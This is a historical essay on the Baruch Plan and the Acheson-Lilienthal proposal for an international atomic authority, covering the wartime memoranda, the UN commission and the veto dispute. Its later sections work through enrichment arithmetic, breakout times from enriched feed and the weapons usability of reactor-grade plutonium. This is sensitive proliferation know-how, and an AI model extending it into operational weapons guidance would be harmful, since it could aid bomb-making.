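# The Baruch Plan and the World-Government Movements of the 1940s

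## The bomb, the American monopoly and the first proposals for control

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to give an international authority control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country, including the United States. Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In the same years, scientists, politicians and private citizens went further and campaigned for a world government strong enough to prevent atomic war, but both efforts had failed by 1950.

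People at the time used "international control" to mean binding international rules, or an international body, for both civil and military uses of atomic energy. Physicists and officials inside the secret wartime bomb project began to argue for it in 1944, a year before the first test. Their papers already raised many of the issues diplomats later fought over, but conspicuously omitted others.

### What a bomb needs

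An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. Two materials could sustain this reaction in a weapon of the 1940s, uranium-235 and plutonium, and both are hard to obtain. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemistry, so a plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, which takes enormous amounts of machinery and electricity. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A country makes it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons in a reactor and extracting it from the intensely radioactive fuel. The United States built plants for uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and for plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Both were part of the Manhattan Project, the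 Army's bomb programme, directed by General Leslie Groves.

Plants of that size are hard to hide, which gave hope to anyone who wanted to control the bomb. But the same materials can also produce heat for a power station when used in a reactor. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 called the peaceful and military development of atomic energy "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. It argued that if nations kept their own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, nobody would have any assurance beyond the promise. In a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published by the Office of the Historian, military planners warned that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be close to being able to make a bomb, and that the industrial know-how therefore deserved the same secrecy. No country had an atomic power station in the 1940s, so all sides were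 bargaining over an industry they only expected to exist.

### The wartime proposals

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project from the British. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, an open letter to the United Nations, Bohr (1950) quoted the memorandum he had written for the American and British governments on 3 July 1944. He had warned that without some agreement on the new materials, any temporary advantage might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the wartime allies to start talking before any question of using the bomb arose. He thought the shared danger could bring rivals together, since each would want security against the others' secret work and could have it only by opening up its own. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he asked for universal access to scientific information and for international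 control over every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date with the science.

This asked a great deal of Joseph Stalin's Soviet Union. Bohr was not naive about Moscow. He had close friends among the leading Soviet physicists and, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, felt certain that the alliance would not outlast the war as things stood. But he left governments and their scientists to work out how control would operate, and the passages he published do not discuss what to do about a state that refuses access or breaks its commitments.

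Bohr approached Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and turned him down. In the note they agreed, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the project), they refused to inform the world with a view to international control, promised each other full collaboration after the war, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Russians had by then known of the American work for two years, since 1942, and that Bohr was aware of this.

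Roosevelt kept the Hyde Park note from his advisers, but Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, guessed roughly what it said. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the President had negotiated with Churchill without advice from the Americans who had studied the subject, and had thought it "only part way through". James Conant, a chemist and Bush's close colleague, agreed. On 30 September 1944 the two men sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, cited in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), see the memorandum as an attempt to rid the government of the belief that Britain and America could keep the bomb to themselves.

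Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation whose staff would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world. This added inspection to the openness Bohr had advocated. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, the scheme had no penalties and left the plants under national control. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

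Roosevelt died in April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing of the project and nothing of the Hyde Park note. In May, Stimson set up an Interim Committee of senior officials, where the advocates of control met opposition from people who saw no need for it. Groves thought that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb, and much of the case for delay rested on this estimate. He had already argued in Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, that a continued American lead would greatly improve the chances of world peace. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead alone and use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so Groves was off by about sixteen years and Bush and Conant by one or two.

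On 6 June Stimson gave Truman the committee's tentative ideas. Every country would publish its atomic work, and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. The United States would disclose no secrets until control was in place. If the Soviets refused, the United States would have time to accumulate enough fissile material (bomb-grade uranium or plutonium) to avoid being caught helpless.

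Some of the project's own scientists thought the government was about to spoil whatever chance there was of international control. Seven of them at the Chicago laboratory, led by the German émigré physicist James Franck, finished a report for Stimson on 11 June 1945. The Franck Report is best known for its plea that the United States demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. The group argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. They also described two ways to police such an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no nation had enough for large-scale bomb production, though this would also rule out atomic power. Alternatively, nations could produce what they liked while the board kept account of every pound of uranium mined. Both methods assumed mutual trust and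 a willingness to give up part of national sovereignty (a state's right to decide matters on its own territory, including armament, without a higher authority), but the group did not explain how to obtain these from Stalin.

The United States did not stage a demonstration of the bomb before using it against Japan. The Interim Committee did advise Truman to tell the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps to suggest later talks on it. But at the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, whose spies had kept him informed, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

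### Stimson's direct approach and Bush's three stages

At Potsdam, Stimson had advised Truman that no control body could work if it had to rely on a police state. By 11 September, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding internal reform in Russia would only cause resentment, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would set off a secret and desperate arms race. He proposed offering Moscow a bargain in which the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Russia and Britain did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all three agreed. The three countries might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

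He stressed above all that the offer had to come from the United States, with British backing, and go directly to Moscow. France, China and the United Nations could join afterwards. He thought Soviet leaders would not take seriously a scheme that emerged from the "loose debates" of a large conference.

His plan included no inspectors, although three months earlier he had described a committee with complete power to inspect. He conceded that the United States might be "gambling on their good faith", but argued that whether Russia got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then. This is a serious argument for making a first approach without inspection, but it does not explain how Washington would have known, a year or two later, whether Soviet work had stopped.

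Truman's Cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, the members mostly argued over whether to share information about the bomb, although the core of the plan was a direct approach to Moscow. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called the bomb "the property of the American people". Robert Patterson, who was taking over Stimson's department, backed Stimson without reservation in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman had told Stimson that he agreed, but on 3 October he informed Congress that he would begin with Britain and Canada, leaving out the Soviet Union. Byrnes meanwhile tried the opposite of Stimson's approach at a foreign ministers' conference in London, hoping that the unspoken threat of the bomb would soften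 the Soviets. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little accomplished.

With the British and Canadian prime ministers due in Washington in mid-November, Byrnes asked Bush on 3 November for a policy paper. Bush proposed three stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. In the last stage they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. This design was attractive because each side would risk a little at a time and could stop if the other cheated. Bush also wanted to ask the Soviets to join in proposing a United Nations agency to run the scheme, which meant negotiating in the sort of forum Stimson had warned against.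 Byrnes liked this partly because it put off dealing with Moscow on substance.

Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, offered a tentative answer. The country would go on making bomb material. When the talks had gone far enough, it could announce that it would stop assembling this material into bombs and store it as bars for later use in power stations. It would invite international inspectors to check the bars once a workable system existed. Bush and Groves acknowledged that the stored material would be unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation". This was a modest sacrifice, and it did not affect the bombs already built. Bush's three-stage plan also left open who would punish a state caught diverting material.

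### The United Nations commission and the veto

Truman, Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada issued a joint declaration on 15 November 1945, drafted largely by Bush. The text, reproduced by the Truman Library (1945), begins with a concession that no nation can keep a monopoly of the weapon. The three leaders also admitted that no system of safeguards (inspection and accounting to catch the diversion of material to weapons) could by itself stop a country bent on aggression. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any nation that would reciprocate. They were stricter than Bush had been about industrial know-how. He had put practical information and inspection into the same stage, while they would release the information only when enforceable safeguards were ready. They also called for a commission under the United Nations, which had come into being three weeks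 earlier.

Byrnes took this proposal to the December meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and they surprised him by accepting the proposal almost whole. They insisted only that the commission report to the Security Council and answer to it on matters of security. Byrnes agreed on 23 December, as the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) show.

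The change mattered because of how the United Nations votes. In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote and a majority decides, but on questions of peace and security the Assembly can only recommend action. The Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force. In 1946 it had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each of the five could veto any substantive decision by voting against it, including a decision to punish that member for breaking an atomic agreement. Most governments in the Assembly leaned towards Washington, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, but in the Council the Soviet Union could use its veto.

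The General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, or UNAEC, on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The members were the states on the Security Council, plus Canada when it had no seat there. The Assembly asked them for specific proposals on four tasks:

- spreading basic scientific knowledge among all nations for peaceful purposes;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to keep its use peaceful;
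- removing atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- protecting states that kept the rules against those that broke them, through inspection and other safeguards.

In their November declaration, Truman, Attlee and King had suggested beginning with scientific exchange and then a survey of raw materials, and had made safeguards a condition for sharing industrial secrets. The foreign ministers meeting in Moscow drew on the declaration's wording and kept its principle of separate stages, each building confidence for the next. But the draft resolution in their communiqué, which Washington cabled to General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo (the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945)), contains neither the order nor the condition. A government could read it as calling for inspection before disarmament or for disarmament before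 inspection, and within six months the two main powers had adopted opposite readings.

The American position took shape in a committee that Byrnes appointed on 7 January 1946 under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary of State. The committee gave the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran federal dams and power stations, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the physics and the central idea. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, recommended that an international authority own or manage the dangerous plants itself. Baruch adopted most of this and added penalties that could not be vetoed. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate,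 Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing a treaty that would ban the bomb first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July 1944 | Bohr's memorandum on control |
| 18 or 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill reject international control at Hyde Park |
| 30 September 1944 | Bush-Conant memorandum |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck Report |
| 16 July 1945 | First atomic test, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
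| 11 September 1945 | Stimson proposes a direct approach to Moscow |
| 15 November 1945 | American-British-Canadian declaration |
| 27 December 1945 | Moscow communiqué, with the draft resolution for a commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan |
| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko presents the Soviet proposal |
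| 31 December 1946 | The UNAEC approves a report based on Baruch's plan; the Soviet Union abstains |
| February 1947 | American campaigners for world government merge as the United World Federalists |
| July 1949 | The UNAEC stops active work |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 11 January 1952 | The General Assembly dissolves the UNAEC |

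## International ownership of mines, plants and bomb materials

Acheson's committee appointed five consultants in January 1946. Lilienthal and Oppenheimer worked with Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who ran engineering policy at General Electric. At first they assumed, as most people then did, that nations would promise not to make atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and the Army gave them access to all the facts they needed. Within seven weeks they had dropped their original idea, concluding unanimously that inspection could not provide security while nations ran their own mines and plants. They proposed that an international body own these instead. The State Department published their report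 on 28 March as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

### Why inspection alone would fail

Under a treaty that banned bombs and allowed atomic power, a nation could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors that make plutonium. These are also most of the steps towards a bomb. The work would be illegal only if its purpose was to make a bomb, and a government could hide that purpose until it diverted the material. Inspectors would have to watch lawful work every day to catch a diversion when it happened.

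The consultants learned from a technical committee set up by the Manhattan Project that a control body would need checks at every step from ore to weapon, and along each alternative route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. These inspectors would read meters and accounts and question staff of every rank. Others would have to keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. The report does not explain how the figure of 300 was calculated, so it is hard to judge how far it would have fallen with better instruments.

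Inspectors without their own laboratories would also soon know less than the people they inspected. Nobody can search for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard", and a government that discovered a cheaper way to enrich uranium would have good reason to keep it secret.

Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human problems of inspection. They doubted that able scientists would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. They expected people, Americans as much as anyone, to resent foreigners with special immunities prying into their mines and factories. Every visit would imply that the host might be cheating. Sooner or later some official would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and a local incident would become a quarrel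 between governments.

Rivalry between states was the underlying problem. Even a state that intended to keep its promise would fear that others might break theirs, and that fear was reason enough to start secret work as insurance. Rich uranium ore lay in only a few places, and the consultants expected nations to compete for it more fiercely than they did for oil. Any plant a country built for its industry would also serve as a military reserve. Inspectors could not remove these motives, and they might strengthen them by treating everyone as a suspect.

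This is a strong argument about hostile great powers that each own a full set of plants. It does not show that inspectors would find nothing, nor did the consultants claim that. They called inspection a vital part of any system and wanted to shrink the task until it was practical. States later accepted inspection of nationally owned plants on a large scale. Rivalry was also an obstacle to the consultants' own plan, because governments too suspicious to rely on each other's promises had the same reason to refuse to hand over their mines and factories. The consultants expected readers to find the plan too idealistic or too radical, and replied that they had looked for alternatives and found "no tolerable answer".

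One alternative, suggested by some responsible people, was to ban atomic energy altogether. The consultants rejected this because they thought policing could not suppress curiosity, and because they expected substantial benefits from peaceful uses. A panel of the project's leading scientists had told the government that trial power stations could be running within a few years, and that radioactive materials for research and medicine might prove more valuable than the power. The consultants wanted to use these prospects to attract scientists. Those who would never join a police force might join an organisation that was building a new industry, much as talented young people had gone into the airlines.

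### The Authority's property and powers

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority (the Authority). It would be a United Nations agency with its own charter, an international staff, and the power to own property and run businesses.

Such a monopoly was conceivable because every route to a bomb started with uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants were sure that no discovery would soon change this, and they dismissed a prediction that engineers would soon extract atomic energy from clay. They also thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion of light nuclei in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but igniting it required a fission bomb, so uranium was still indispensable.

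The consultants also put thorium, a metal somewhat more common than uranium, under the Authority as a margin for error. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction without uranium, but a country with a fair amount of uranium can use a reactor to turn thorium into another bomb material. A country that diverted a modest amount of uranium could therefore make a large supply of explosive.

The Authority would first have to find the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a continuous world survey by geologists, who would need the right to enter any region and to return as knowledge improved. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit, run the mines and refineries, keep the stocks, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels.

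The refined uranium would go to the Authority's own plants. The Authority would run the plants for separating uranium-235 and the reactors for making plutonium, including their successors at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Plutonium reactors give off much heat, and the consultants hoped that new designs would turn it into electricity. The Authority could hand over the electricity at the generators or supply steam instead, and the host country would decide how to distribute and use the energy.

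Research on atomic explosives would also belong to the Authority alone. Its purpose was to prevent atomic war, but the consultants argued that it should study how to make better bombs, because the field was in its infancy and a ban on research would leave the world ignorant of what a secret programme might achieve. The risk was that scientists recruited from many countries could take the knowledge home with them.

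The Authority would lease reactor fuel to nations, keeping title to it and supplying it only in denatured form, mixed with another isotope to make it unfit for bombs. A government that wanted a reactor would submit the design for approval and advice. In a power reactor, the builders might have to fix the iron or lead parts permanently in place so that nobody could later replace them with uranium to breed plutonium. The lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to enter. They would visit often, mainly to help the operators, and would see whatever an inspector needed to see.

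| Step | The Authority | Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium ore | surveys, owns or leases, mines and refines | give access and receive compensation |
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | owns and runs all the plants | choose the site within their borders and use the power |
| Research on explosives | carries it out | none |
| Reactor fuel | owns it and leases it out denatured | use it under licence |
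| Research, isotope and power reactors on denatured fuel | approves designs and visits | build and run them |
| Tracers, medicine and general research | takes part | mostly free |

If the Authority suspected a place that was neither on the survey's route nor under a lease, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants thought this would intrude little enough on sovereignty to be practical, but admitted that it raised many further questions. The power to make a request would be weak, because a government with something to hide could refuse. Other governments would then have to decide how far to treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

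The consultants left much else open. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, although five governments held a veto there. They listed questions about compensation for ore, which mines to run when the world did not need all of them, and how an international agency would dispose of large amounts of power inside a national economy. They believed these questions could be answered and left them to the charter's drafters. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House of Representatives, faulted American diplomacy for relying too heavily on a technical plan of control. The consultants had, however, acknowledged the limits of their work, calling it "a place to begin".

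### An unauthorised mine as a danger signal

International ownership would make violations easier for inspectors to prove. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal from the day it opens, whatever the owner plans to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light", and other governments would not have to wait for evidence that the ore was going into bombs. The same would hold for a reactor that made plutonium, or even for the first steps towards building one.

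The consultants also wanted warning signals that were clear, simple and vivid, so that the public would understand them. Governments can argue for months over whether a reactor's records are in order, and a public that cannot follow the argument will not support strong action. A government interfering with one of the Authority's own plants would be the clearest signal.

The consultants thought a hidden programme would be very hard to sustain. A country might camouflage one installation or put it somewhere remote. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that making a threatening number of bombs takes a chain of large, unusual operations, from the mine onwards, and argues that nobody could hide them all. The Authority's staff would work in mines, plants and laboratories in many countries and would hear what was going on. Because the Authority would also be in the power business, it could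 learn where large amounts of electricity were going, and enrichment plants used enormous amounts. For these reasons, the consultants planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

Two of the facts behind this have since changed. In 1946 geologists knew of only a few rich deposits. Ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo was typically 65 per cent uranium, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article published by the Los Alamos laboratory. By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than people had believed, and Summerscales judges that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Enrichment plants have also shrunk. The consultants thought the plants would probably always be huge and use a great deal of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern plants, which spin uranium gas in centrifuges, use roughly a fiftieth of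 the electricity that gaseous diffusion needed for the same work.

Even if ore is common and a plant fits into an ordinary industrial building, the rule would still make any unlicensed mine or centrifuge hall a violation in itself. But the Authority would have to search far more to find one, which would take the large inspectorate that the consultants were trying to avoid.

### Why the Authority would spread its plants

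Any nation with an army might seize the Authority's property on its soil. To protect against this, the charter would contain a plan for distributing plants and stockpiles so that no nation held a decisive share. A government that seized those on its soil would know that its rivals could do the same. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not suggest that the Authority could defend its plants, and any United Nations guard would be only a token.

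The Authority would have to build dangerous plants in countries that had none. In 1946 the whole apparatus was in the United States, and other nations had to rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes. The consultants openly acknowledged this, and thought that nations which feared the United States would feel safer only once the Authority was running similar plants within their borders.

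The second purpose was to gain time. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb-grade material as small as practical, hold as much material as possible in denatured or dilute form, and design its plants to be hard to convert to military production. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war. Other governments could use that time to act against it or to arm themselves from the plants on their own territory.

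The most obvious objection is that the scheme would equip several countries to make bombs. If it collapsed after ten years, each major power would be left with an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor and engineers who knew how to run it. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end in five to twenty years, with or without an agreement. As they saw it, the realistic alternative to international plants in other countries was national plants in those same countries, built in secret and without warning. They added that the existing plants would still be in the United States during the transition, so the country would be ahead if the scheme broke down early.

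The balance of plants would protect smaller countries less. The consultants promised that none of "the major powers" would need to feel insecure, but if a country seized a plant, a neighbour with none on its own territory could not do the same. The balance would also determine where the by-product power went, so a nation short of coal and rivers might badly want one of the Authority's big reactors and be refused it.

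A year's warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The consultants expected nations to respond "alone or in concert" and proposed no penalties. Baruch added penalties three months later.

### The line between safe and dangerous activities

Despite the dangers of atomic energy, the consultants did not want the Authority to run all of it. They thought that people would find a total monopoly hard to live under. It would upset industry in the United States and elsewhere, and bring back many of the suspicions and irritations that had led the consultants to reject inspection. Without outside competitors, the Authority would also tend towards what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls "bureaucratic inbreeding". The consultants therefore looked for work that nations and companies could do on their own without getting closer to a bomb.

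Their test was physical. A bomb-maker has to solve three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making that into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". On this test a uranium mine is dangerous even though it is a long way from a bomb. The dangerous activities were:

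- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium by any known method;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research and development on atomic explosives.

Safe activities included the use of radioactive tracers, minute amounts of which let doctors and chemists follow a substance through a body or a reaction. Small research reactors were also safe if they ran on denatured fuel at low power, because they would contain too little material for a bomb, and the wrong kind. Even a dozen or more in one country would not produce a significant amount of plutonium.

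Power reactors were the difficult case. The consultants considered reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that would run on denatured uranium-235 or plutonium and contain much more material than a research reactor. They called these reactors "more marginal" but still classed them as safe, so long as someone supervised their design, construction and operation. To make bombs from such a reactor, a government would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and set up a bomb factory. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and would yield only a small number of bombs.

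This classification mattered because most governments wanted atomic energy for power. Safe reactors would burn material that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would generate power as they made it. The consultants calculated that for each kilowatt from safe reactors, dangerous plants would have to generate about one kilowatt. If atomic power developed on a large scale, the Authority would therefore own about half of it and nations could compete over the rest. Without denatured fuel, the nations' half would largely disappear.

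The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. New discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous, and the Authority would then have to take back work that a nation had already invested in. The consultants could not yet say which changes the member governments would have to approve, which might go to a United Nations body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could make on its own.

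### Denaturing uranium

The report does not explain how denaturing works, because the details were secret. Time magazine called the report's brief passage on denaturing "the heart & soul" of the document and wrote that only a handful of insiders knew the method. To denature uranium-235, the Authority would mix it with enough uranium-238 that the mixture would still run a reactor but would not explode in a practical bomb. Because the two isotopes share the same chemistry, a government that wanted the uranium-235 back would need an isotope separation plant.

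*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is more cautious about denatured material than many of its readers were. The consultants wrote that the material did not "readily lend" itself to explosives and was unusable by any method then known, unless someone removed the denaturant. They said that removal was possible and would take a good deal of skill, but that the plants could be smaller than those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. They also conceded that better bomb designs might one day use the material without removing the denaturant, though they thought this doubtful and certain to need a major effort.

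Most of these qualifications disappeared in public discussion. General Groves convened a group of the project's leading scientists, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) released their statement. The twelve signatories included two of the consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas, along with Hans Bethe, who had headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. They wrote that a control system that relied on denaturing alone would not be safe, and that the consultants had never claimed otherwise.

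They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years, or "some months" if the plants already existed. The statement, reprinted with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, warns against counting on even a year unless there is reasonable assurance that no such plants exist. The consultants had hoped that denatured fuel would make heavy inspection unnecessary, but it would give a long warning only if a thorough search had already established that the country had no hidden enrichment plant.

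Modern arithmetic shows how much a hidden plant could gain. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which express how much sorting of isotopes a plant has to do. The starting point is a function that gives each mixture a value according to the fraction x of uranium-235 in it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of the material that leaves the plant minus the total value of the material that went in, with each value multiplied by the material's mass in kilograms.

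A plant that makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent uranium-235, a typical grade for weapons, might leave 0.3 per cent in its waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent. Because the same amount of uranium-235 must come out as goes in, the plant needs (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kg, of natural uranium, and it discards about 217 kg. The product has 1.8 units of value and the waste 1,253.8, compared with 1,062.6 for the natural uranium, an increase of about 193 units.

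If the plant starts from uranium at 20 per cent, the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium under present-day rules, it needs only (90 − 0.3) / (20 − 0.3), or about 4.6 kg, of feed. The sum becomes 1.8 for the product plus 20.5 for the waste minus 3.8 for the feed, or about 18.5 units. Making that feed from natural uranium takes about 174.5 units, so the two steps together take 193 units, the same total as before.

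About nine-tenths of the work of making bomb-grade uranium, which is 90 per cent uranium-235, is complete when the material reaches 20 per cent. Most of the work is removing uranium-238, and by that point the plant has reduced 218 kg of material to less than 5 kg.

The table applies these figures to 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly enough for one simple bomb, in a hypothetical plant that can do 5,000 units of work a year.

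| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 5,456 kg | 4,823 units | about 50 weeks |
| Enriched to 5% | 477 kg | 1,389 units | about 14 weeks |
| Enriched to 20% | 114 kg | 462 units | about 5 weeks |

These times leave out converting the fuel to gas, adjusting the plant and shaping the metal. They are too short for the gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s, which held large amounts of material and took a long time to settle after a change in operation. But the ratios hold for any technology. With 20 per cent fuel instead of natural uranium, a country with a hidden plant could make its first bomb about ten times faster or, if it was willing to wait 50 weeks, use a plant a tenth of the size, which would be easier to hide. This fits the twelve scientists' statement in 1946 that removing the denaturant needed plants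 like those at Oak Ridge but on a smaller scale.

Where no plant exists, most of the delay is the time needed to build one, and the estimate of one to three years was reasonable for the technology of the day. Diluting the fuel further also adds to the delay, since fuel at 5 per cent takes three times as much work to enrich to bomb grade as fuel at 20 per cent. Today's ordinary power reactors run on uranium at about 5 per cent or less.

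Another drawback of uranium-238 as a denaturant is that it turns into plutonium in a reactor. The consultants said that a safe power reactor would make no new fissile material if it contained no "additional" uranium or thorium. But fuel diluted to 20 per cent is four-fifths uranium-238. Some of that would become plutonium as the reactor ran, and a country could extract the plutonium from the used fuel chemically, without isotope separation. The Authority would have had to collect the used fuel promptly to prevent this.

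### Denaturing plutonium

The denaturant for plutonium forms in the reactor. The reactor first produces plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb-makers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a bomb, one of these neutrons can start the chain reaction before the plutonium is fully compressed, so that the bomb blows itself apart early, with much less force. Removing the plutonium-240 is harder than separating uranium isotopes, because plutonium-240 is only one mass unit heavier than plutonium-239, while uranium-238 is three units heavier than uranium-235.

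A country might not need to remove the denaturant. Los Alamos had faced the same problem in 1944, when its physicists found that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240 for a bomb that fired one piece of metal into another. They switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium together much faster, and the Nagasaki bomb worked this way. Los Alamos had therefore already overcome a low concentration of the denaturant, in about a year, which makes the consultants' doubt that "more ingenious methods" would make denatured material usable look optimistic. The scientists' statement of April 1946 was closer to the truth in conceding that for some materials denaturing would not rule out a weapon, though it would cut the weapon's effectiveness "by a large factor".

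The US Department of Energy later went much further, stating in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, although some are less convenient and efficient than others. Even a bomb of 1945 design that went off too early would explode with the force of roughly a thousand tons of TNT or more. This is a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's force but enough to wreck the centre of a city.

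The best-known evidence is an American underground test of 1962. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes it as a successful explosion of less than 20 kilotons that confirmed reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a bomb. The government declassified this result in July 1977.

The definition of "reactor-grade" has changed since the 1962 test. *DOE Facilities*, part of an official account of the American plutonium stock, lists three grades: weapon grade has less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, fuel grade has from 7 to just under 19 per cent, and reactor grade has 19 per cent or more. In 1962 there was no fuel grade, and everything above weapon grade counted as reactor grade. The test material could therefore have been much purer than the plutonium in the used fuel of an ordinary power station. Jones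 (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used...*, notes the irony that a test which seemed to settle the question has produced some of the fiercest controversy about it, because so few details are public. The test alone is weak evidence about plutonium with a high plutonium-240 content. However, the department's 1997 judgement covers virtually all mixtures, and the physics supports it, since plutonium-240 makes a bomb less predictable but does not prevent the explosion.

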